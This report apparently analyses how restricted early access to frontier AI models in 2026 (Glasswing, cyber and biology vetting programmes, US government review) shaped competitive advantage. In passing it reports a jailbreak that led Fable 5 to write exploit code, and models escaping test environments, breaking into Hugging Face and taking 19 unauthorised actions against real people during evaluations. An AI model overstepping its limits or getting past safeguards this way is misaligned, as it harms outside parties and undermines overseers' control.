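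Some of the know-how spread too. Cisco published the design of its system for checking code. Anthropic offered other customers' security teams, on request, the scanning tools and custom instructions it had developed with the partners. It also launched Claude Security, a scanning product that used its public models, and in three weeks customers used one of those models to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This helped the excluded firms, but Anthropic was also selling security tools to companies it had just warned about how much danger they were in.

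Partners keep the other benefits. Their private code has fewer security flaws, while rivals have to do the same work later, perhaps with more attackers looking. But rivals can use whatever model is on sale by then, so this lead should shrink as public models improve. The partners' staff also have a head start in directing Mythos, which should fade in the same way. The advantage from the partners' internal tools probably lasts a little longer, because each tool fits one company's code and nobody else can use it.

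Sales claims could last longest, since a security company can tell customers for years that it was one of the eleven that Anthropic trusted first. Just Security expects a larger version of this effect, in which organisations that can't defend themselves move their systems to the cloud services of a few companies with access to the best models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft stood to gain both as partners and by reselling Mythos to other participants through their clouds. If customers did move, switching costs would keep them there after such models became common. This is the most plausible way for partners to keep some advantage, but so far it is only a prediction.

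Anthropic's own lasting gain may be the feedback it received. Partners shared what worked, and reviewers sorted thousands of the model's findings into real bugs and false alarms. These records would be valuable for training a model that finds bugs better, if Anthropic uses them that way. They also nearly meet Hagiu and Wright's conditions for data that protects a company's lead.

### Partners compared with excluded firms

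Mosk's study is the only one so far to compare partners with firms that lacked access. Mosk counts the flaws that firms disclosed each month in public databases from October 2025 to September 2026. The group with access contains the eleven named partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, none of which could have joined. Mosk then compares how fast disclosures grew in the two groups.

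Monthly flaw counts at the partner firms grew about 120% more than at other firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws a month for each firm, on top of an earlier average of 29. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. The firms' own security teams found about 4 flaws a month before the launch and 32 after, and companies took no longer than before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported. Mosk also ran the same test with a pretend launch date a year earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the partners were already pulling ahead.

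But Chinese router makers are not the partners' main commercial rivals, and they had weaker models and different disclosure rules. Mosk therefore also compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including nine security vendors and five big banks. This comparison stops in May, before the June expansion could have given any of them access. The partners' disclosures grew only about 40% more than this group's, and this estimate is less certain. The shorter period partly explains the smaller gap, because the partners' lead over the Chinese firms was also small at first, at about 30% in April and 70% in May. Some of the 26 may also have had access as organisations that Anthropic didn't name, which would make the measured gap too small.

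The lead over Chinese firms did not shrink in the months after general release. This is only weak evidence of a residual advantage, because the partners had moved up to Mythos 5 and Chinese firms still couldn't use any Anthropic model. A proper test would require a period in which both sides could buy the same models.

Excluded firms may also have benefited. Independent researchers who had worked only on partners' code before the launch reported 57% fewer flaws there afterwards, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Competition from the partners' own AI led them to look elsewhere. Mosk warns that part of the drop may continue an earlier trend.

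It is also unclear whether the extra discoveries made partners safer. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but this was because partners disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited stayed the same. Any benefit may come later, since attackers probably developed most of their 2026 exploits before the launch. These attacks are also too rare for six months of data to settle the question.

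No published study yet compares the share prices, revenue or customer numbers of partners with those of excluded rivals, so the only evidence is scattered price movements. CrowdStrike rose 6.2% on the day of the announcement and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. But they had fallen 7% and 6% in one day in late March, when news of the model first came out, so the rise only roughly offset that loss. Two days after the launch, software and security shares dropped again, as CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports. Investors seem to have been reacting mainly to the threat that AI posed to the whole industry. An event study could separate the effect of access from the effect of that threat by comparing the named security companies with similar ones on the same days. However, some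 organisations with access were not named, so a company that looks excluded might have had it too.

### Whether the gap can close again

The Stimson Center warns about precedent, but a more pessimistic argument that circulated soon after the announcement is that the gap cannot close at all. According to this argument, anyone with a few dollars could use roughly the best model in the world from the launch of ChatGPT until Mythos, the first model that a leading laboratory considered too dangerous to sell that way. Every later model, the argument goes, will be stronger and so at least as dangerous, and the other leading laboratories have similar policies, so none of them will go back to selling its best model to everyone. Meanwhile, the people with access use it to get further ahead. Security makes this worse, because in a conflict the side with better defences gains at the other's expense.

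A common objection is that Mythos was less special than it looked. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable in capability, and the security company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the results to the system around the model, including its computing power and the software that guides it through the code, and concludes that others can build the same thing. Hugging Face has an interest in this conclusion because it hosts open models.

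Mythos was clearly ahead on other tests. Mosk cites ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7, and GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model released in June, 21.4. On a set of 898 real flaws, Mythos wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. The public version of GPT-5.5 also blocks the riskiest security requests. So about two weeks after the announcement, a firm outside Glasswing could buy a fairly good substitute for finding bugs, but nothing as good for proving that a bug was dangerous.

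Anthropic never expected the lead to last, and on 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That is a strong argument against the view that the partners' head start on Mythos itself was permanent. It doesn't answer the pessimists, who accept that the public will eventually get a model as good as Mythos but claim it will never again have the best model of the day. The test of that claim is whether the delay between the restricted model and the public one gets longer or shorter.

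By that standard, the pessimists were wrong about most uses of AI but may be right about security. Nine weeks after the announcement, the public could buy a model built on Mythos for writing, research and ordinary programming, but only vetted users had access to its strongest hacking abilities. That group has grown since April, when Anthropic was choosing its members by invitation. A growing number of defenders can now get access by applying, which makes the gap a smaller problem than a permanent divide would be.

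The Stimson essay describes a restriction that is harder to justify on security grounds. At first, Fable 5 also passed requests about distillation, the method behind Alpaca, to the older model without notifying users. Researchers protested, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Blocking distillation may keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it also protects the developer's lead after general release, when a temporary head start is no longer justified.

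Anthropic may also have limited access because of cost. Schneier argues that Mythos was very expensive to run and that Anthropic seemed to lack the computing power to sell it widely, so the company made "a virtue out of necessity". The Hindustan Times suspects marketing, as some researchers did with GPT-2, and notes that scarcity goes well with premium prices. If Schneier is right, few firms could have bought Mythos in April even without a safety limit, and early access gave partners less of an advantage than it seemed to. Cost can't have been a lasting obstacle, though, since Anthropic was selling a model built on Mythos to the public by June.

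### Anthropic's own growth

Anthropic grew quickly during and after the window, but Mythos doesn't necessarily explain that growth. Investors already valued the company at nearly $1 trillion on 2 June, a week before general release, according to Insider.gr's Greek news report *Σε πάνω από 15 νέες χώρες ανοίγει τα «φτερά» του το Mythos*. Customers outside the programme couldn't yet buy a model of this class, so they were buying Anthropic's public models, including two new versions of Claude Opus released during the window, in April and May.

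The Ramp figures on business customers, which earlier showed Anthropic overtaking OpenAI, are rough evidence that the selected-access window did not drive Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's share grew by about 1.9 percentage points a month from April to September 2026, compared with about 2.2 points a month in the year to April. Over the same five months, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to anyone who wanted it, and its share rose by 8.3 points to Anthropic's 9.4. Anthropic's lead therefore widened by only about one point.

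The check has limits. Ramp's index ignores spending, so it would miss a large contract with a Glasswing bank. OpenAI isn't a clean comparison because it also had a restricted programme for security specialists. The June export order cost Anthropic some sales, and the window itself cost it the credits it gave away and the nine weeks of Mythos sales it turned down. The figures do rule out the simple explanation that the company rose because of a restricted launch in April.

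The political gain is easier to see, but it was unstable. In March 2026 the US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Just Security, Mythos led the administration to reconsider, and several agencies were soon working around the ban to test the model. Anthropic also talked regularly with officials about what Mythos could do, and it invited other companies to help it set industry standards. Such access to officials can shape permanent rules. Yet within days of general release, the same government forced Anthropic to take both of its new models off the market.

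## Vetting programmes for cyber and biology models

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic made Project Glasswing part of a larger scheme called the Cyber Verification Program. Vetted users get current models "and new models moving forward", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and Anthropic set no end date. OpenAI made a similar change to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model launched as a preview in April. The preview ended on 11 September, but customers must still pass OpenAI's vetting. In both cases a temporary limit became a trusted access programme, a standing scheme that vets users before giving them a less restricted model.

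A standing programme has no end date, and each new restricted model can renew members' lead over outsiders, so the lead need not fade. Suppose each model gives vetted firms 2 extra points of market share, and that this lead again shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a month, halving about every seven months. If a new model arrives every three months, the combined lead eventually moves between about 5.7 points just before a release and 7.7 just after it (2 / (1 − e^−0.3) ≈ 7.7) for as long as the programme runs. The 2 points are invented, but the three months are realistic, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and had replaced it twice by November. The lead exists only over firms that can't get in, so its size depends on whom the programmes admit.

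### How OpenAI vets security workers

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). These figures are the programme's intended size, not a count of approved members.

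TestingCatalog reports that individuals apply through ChatGPT and verify their identity. Approved users get OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer refusals on requests that could serve either attack or defence. Those willing to prove more about their work can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. It can also analyse compiled software for malware and flaws without the source code. OpenAI gave this version first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Customers who want OpenAI to store none of their data may face limits, because OpenAI can see little of how they use the model.

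OpenAI has named US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the participants. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British governments' AI testing institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards. GPT-5.5-Cyber came next, though OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defensive teams. By November there was also a GPT-6 Cyber.

### Anthropic's three tiers

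Until October, the Cyber Verification Program had one tier, which offered looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos was reserved for Glasswing members. On 21 August Anthropic said it would open Mythos-class models to ordinary applicants, starting with defensive work such as checking whether a reported flaw is real (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The October version opened this access and split the programme into three tiers.

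| Level of access | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time | Attack trials completed, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | No application | No limit | None | 0 |
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days | 4 |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks | 34 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Up to 25 | No target | Not given |

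Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its guide for applicants, describes the rules for each tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten exercises in planning and carrying out a multistage attack, under each tier's safeguards. For ordinary customers, the safeguards stopped every trial at the first prompt. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 68% of the trials, almost exactly the 67.6% that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports for it without safeguards. Red Team Access, the middle tier, therefore lifts nearly every block on this kind of work, while the lowest tier keeps most of them.

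The checks get stricter with the level of access. For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration details and confirms that its staff use two-factor login and that it replaces its software's keys at least every seven days. Firms that want Red Team Access must also run background checks and control their outgoing network traffic. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Without either, it must, among other things, have existed for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Even a well-funded new firm may struggle to meet those conditions.

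Anthropic left independent researchers out of Glasswing, but they can now get Defense Access if they have a record of reporting flaws. They can't get a higher level of access, however good that record is.

The original selection of Glasswing members still has its clearest effect in the top tier. Newcomers must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers, and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Glasswing members enter without a new review for the models they already use, Help Net Security reports. This advantage is limited, because a typical software company has little need to test attacks on such systems.

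Price is a much smaller obstacle than it was. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% below the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

Some members already use their acceptance in marketing. According to TechIntelPro, MIND, which sells software that stops data leaks, presents its place in the Cyber Verification Program as a distinction that rivals lack and tells customers that membership makes its product more accurate. Glasswing partners could make the same kind of sales claim. The claim should lose value as more vendors join, and the two-day application review suggests that many will.

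### Restricted models for biology

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April, two days after GPT-5.4-Cyber. GPT-Rosalind helps scientists search the literature, analyse genetic data, form hypotheses and plan experiments. OpenAI restricted access because the same abilities could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. More than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

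OpenAI's first named customers were the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the non-profit Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. At first, only business customers in the United States could apply. They had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Preview use did not draw on credits customers had already bought, as i-SCOOP notes, so early users also got a discount. OpenAI later admitted organisations in other countries, including the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and began charging published prices on 5 October.

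Rosalind now has its own tiers. Discovery, which is monitored more strictly, covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and interpreting protocols. Research covers frontier biology, and only a limited set of organisations in that tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Nobody may build Rosalind into a product for outside customers. Laboratories at US universities can apply for free seats, and public-health and biodefence teams can apply for free use through OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Under a separate scheme, vetted biologists can use OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards.

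Anthropic opened its strongest models to biologists later than to security teams. In August, it told scientists that its public Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug-development questions, and that biologists had to use the weaker Opus models. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that Fable 5 passed questions on subjects including virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic was then enrolling the first participants in a Mythos programme that it developed with the US government. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* mentions that Google has also launched Gemini tools for life scientists, but Google does not appear to run a comparable vetting scheme.

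The restricted model had a modest scientific advantage. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports that, in the company's own tests, an updated Rosalind scored 27.5% in medicinal chemistry against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics. The gap was wider on questions about real laboratory protocols, at 63.2% against 55.8%. A company outside the programme could therefore use GPT-5.5 as a fairly close substitute for many tasks. Refusals may matter more than scores, though, because GPT-5.5 would be little help with toxin research if it refused to discuss toxins.

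### Whether the first drug companies keep a lead

Data probably gives the first customers little advantage that latecomers can't match. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, so Amgen's experiments shouldn't improve the model that Moderna uses, or OpenAI's next one. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, most learning stays within a single user. Amgen's own records are valuable, but it had them before Rosalind existed. Early access gave it a few months to connect those records to the model and find out where the model makes mistakes, and a competitor can do the same work later.

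Anthropic may learn more from such arrangements than its partners do. It has worked with six drug developers, including Bristol Myers Squibb, to find the strengths and limits of its models in real projects, according to Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026).

Patents could make a short lead last far longer. In most countries the patent goes to the first company to file, and it runs for 20 years from the filing date. Some early results are the kind that companies patent. Divergence Labs, another of Anthropic's partners, used Claude to generate about 35,000 molecular designs in a month for a possible food-allergy treatment. In initial experiments, three seemed better than the standard medicine at removing the immune molecule IgE from immune cells, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to use Claude AI to help discover new lifesaving drugs*. BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010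 variants of two antibody fragments in ten weeks, and the best cancer-targeting variant bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the original.

The Rosalind preview lasted just under five months. If it let a drug company file a patent application five months earlier, that would change who gets the patent only if a rival would have filed on the same invention within those five months. If the chance of a rival filing is 1 in 60 each month, the earlier filing would decide who gets the patent about 8% of the time (1 − (59/60)^5 ≈ 0.08). In a crowded field, where the monthly chance might be 1 in 10, it would do so about 41% of the time. Both monthly rates are illustrative. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, so most applications from the preview period won't be public until late 2027 or early 2028.

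Outside a patent race, the five-month preview is a small part of drug development. OpenAI estimates that it takes 10 to 15 years to get from choosing a biological target to US approval, so the preview covered at most about 4% of that time.

Contracts look like a weaker source of advantage for the drug companies. An Amgen executive calls the company's work with OpenAI a "unique collaboration" in a testimonial that OpenAI published, but any eligible organisation can now apply for Rosalind. The contracts help OpenAI more. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another of its biology schemes, which is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. A drug company that wants fewer restrictions under that scheme has to be a customer first, and once it has built its research around Rosalind, it becomes harder to switch to another supplier.

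### When the gatekeeper is also a competitor

The companies that vet applicants also sell products that compete with the applicants' products. Anthropic's own code scanner, Claude Security, began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August, while outside vendors' products were to get the model later. Anthropic argued that people who receive only a finished patch or alert can't steer the model into writing an attack. As Anthropic accepted, this applies equally to a rival's scanner, so safety alone doesn't explain why its own product went first. However, Anthropic could test and monitor its own product more easily than someone else's.

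Vendors can now apply to use these models in their own security products, one product at a time. They must describe what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. A competitor of Claude Security that uses these models therefore has to explain its product to Anthropic before selling it.

The best-known case of a supplier cutting off a customer for commercial reasons involved no vetting. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the AI coding startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that those reports were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us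 to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said. He added that computing capacity was also short, and Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)* (2025) reported that he wanted to save it for customers who would stay.

Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew, and OpenAI never completed the purchase. Anthropic had launched a rival tool, Claude Code, that February, but Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot also competed with it and seemed to have the new Claude 4 models on launch day, The American Bazaar reported. Windsurf evidently lost access because a rival laboratory might buy it, not merely because it competed with Anthropic's product. Its users could still reach Claude Sonnet 4 by supplying their own keys, so the cut made Windsurf less convenient but didn't remove Claude entirely.

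Kaplan gave a commercial reason openly, and a company is generally free to choose its customers. A vetting programme makes such decisions harder to judge, because a refusal on safety grounds can look the same from outside as a commercial one. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has used vetting to keep a competitor out, but there is no good way to check without published refusal figures or an outside audit.

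The conflict is starting to appear in biology. Anthropic bought the biotechnology company Mithril Medicine in July 2026, and Mithril's treatments for two rare forms of muscular dystrophy became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects. Anthropic also has a working laboratory, has bought another startup, Coefficient Bio, and has the chief executive of the drug company Novartis on its board, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A Novartis competitor applying for Mythos may reasonably want to know who sees its application. For now, Anthropic's work overlaps little with that of drug companies. Anthropic says it will work on diseases they find financially unattractive, and Mithril had one employee, its founder.

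### Wider access and the missing appeal

The case for vetting programmes over invitation lists is strong. Glasswing had only about 200 organisations even after its June expansion, whereas OpenAI was aiming for thousands of people from April. OpenAI also didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective checks that it could automate over time. Standard criteria leave less room for favouritism than private invitations, even when the company writes the criteria itself.

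The restrictions are also narrow. On a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. A law firm or an ordinary software company loses almost nothing by using the public version. Security teams can also review their own code and patch known flaws without applying for vetted access.

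Competition between programmes also prevents any one laboratory from controlling access to strong cyber tools, because a security team that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI. This protection would weaken if both laboratories adopted the same criteria or took advice from the same government officials.

Neither company clearly states who may appeal a refusal. At Anthropic, a rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Approved users who think a safeguard wrongly blocked them can submit a form for staff to review, according to an email Anthropic (2026) sent to one user. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI tells organisations that ask about a Rosalind decision to follow the instructions in their notice or contact customer support. Its separate terms for biologists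 also let it suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, according to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

All of these routes lead back to the company that made the decision. That may be enough for a researcher whose photo ID could not be read, but not for a vendor that suspects Anthropic of protecting its own scanner from competition. In Specialized Access, where US officials take part in the review, it is also unclear whether a refused company would learn if the AI developer or the officials had objected.

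## The US government's control of release in 2026

Developers decide who joins most vetting programmes, although US officials help review applicants for Anthropic's top tier. For about four weeks in June and July 2026, the government had the final say over who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on 12 June and approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model on 26 June. Both limits had ended by 9 July. But in those weeks officials and companies set up longer-lasting arrangements, including a review process with secret terms and no end date.

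### The order of 2 June

The government's concern began with Mythos. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Dario Amodei came to Washington in April and in effect announced a "cyber weapon". Sacks accused Amodei of alarming officials but conceded "some truth" in the warning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. On 19 May a White House office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Reflection AI on a planned executive order, Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reports. Trump withdrew an early version of the order because of concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration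 with AI Developers*. That draft gave the government 90 days with a model before wider release, and the final version gave it 30, Tom's Hardware reports.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which AI systems are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may voluntarily ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

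Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its partners, though press reports usually describe them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave only its partners access for nine weeks, as in Project Glasswing, the public would wait about three months.

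The administration issued the order to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing had initially left out most organisations of this kind. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. However, it provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds it unclear how agencies would pay for the work.

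### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a compulsory power. Officials used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 had gone on sale three days earlier. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

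Anthropic later traced the directive to a report from Amazon, its investor and Glasswing partner. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

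Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. The government has not published its evidence. Judging by the public evidence, the directive did little to keep a dangerous ability from attackers, because they could already get the same help elsewhere.

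The shutdown produced one safety improvement, a new Anthropic filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found them extremely strong. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

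The general case for checking models before release became stronger after the directive. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute then recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, while testing that model and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next flagship. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Even so, officials had good reason to want to see such models early.

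### OpenAI's approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, at the government's request. OpenAI sent officials the customers' names and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). It did not name the customers publicly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 24 June.

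OpenAI cooperated, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from security teams, businesses and foreign partners. The company presented the limit as the quickest route to a wider release. Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it had not built a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI rated it below the "critical" level in its own safety policy.

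General release followed on 9 July, so the approved customers had a head start of 13 days. This gave them less of an advantage in security work, because OpenAI rated Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploit writing, and Glasswing's original partners had used Mythos Preview since April. The approved customers probably gained most in ordinary programming, where Sol was OpenAI's best model. Thirteen days is enough time to test a model, but few large firms could choose a supplier, sign a contract and move their work across in that time.

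Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had approved access by early August. De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but calls the unpublished list "industrial policy without accountability". Smaller firms, researchers and civil society groups have no standing to negotiate a place on it.

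Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the United States had run an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" regime. The June order formally excludes licences, but in practice Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 until officials agreed, and OpenAI could not comfortably sell Sol to a customer they rejected. Lutnick described the government's work with Anthropic as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

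### The secret framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials met with companies to go through it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those attending, and Nolan adds Google. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

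The public knows about the framework through people briefed on the meetings. It covers models that have state-of-the-art abilities, pose national security risks and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters private. The framework does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). If officials enforce the limit on employees' access, it would reduce the developer's private head start.

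Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency, rather than the security services, to run the process. The administration can reasonably keep its tests classified, since attackers could learn from them which abilities matter most. Attackers seem to have less to gain from knowing how long a review lasts or how officials choose partners.

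Secrecy also puts uninvited companies at a disadvantage, because they can't tell whether a model they are building will need review. Even the invited companies rely largely on memory, because officials did not let them photograph or scan the final document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies they would know one when they made it. As long as the rule stays this vague, knowing the officials who interpret it will be a bigger advantage than having read it.

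### Did later models go through a partner window?

Neither laboratory publicly repeated the government-approved customer list for its next major release. In August OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the delay to the company's own safety policy and mentions no government request. By then OpenAI's tests had shown that Astra could find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and use them to run commands on the computer running it.

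OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. Members of Daybreak, its access programme for security defenders, got the model first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The most advanced hacking functions went only to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026). OpenAI did not name the companies.

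Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November, the day it announced the model, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and two private evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release, but it names no US agency. US officials may still have seen the model, since Anthropic promised in June to give them early access. Because the review is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has had access to any model for 30 days.

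| Model | Who chose the first users | Wait before general release | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 weeks | Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, with government clearance | 13 days | Most sensitive cyber abilities |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Days, as planned at launch | Advanced cyber functions |
| Fable 5.2 | No selected users | None | Mythos 5.2 |

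Between April and November, the period when only selected customers could use a new model for ordinary work shrank to almost nothing, so the first customers for a general model have little time to build a lead. Only the restrictions on hacking abilities became permanent.

### What officials gained

The June directive lasted less than three weeks, but the commitments Anthropic made during it have no end date. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, share threat reports with them before publication, and provide staff and computing power for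 government research. Some of these commitments formalised nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

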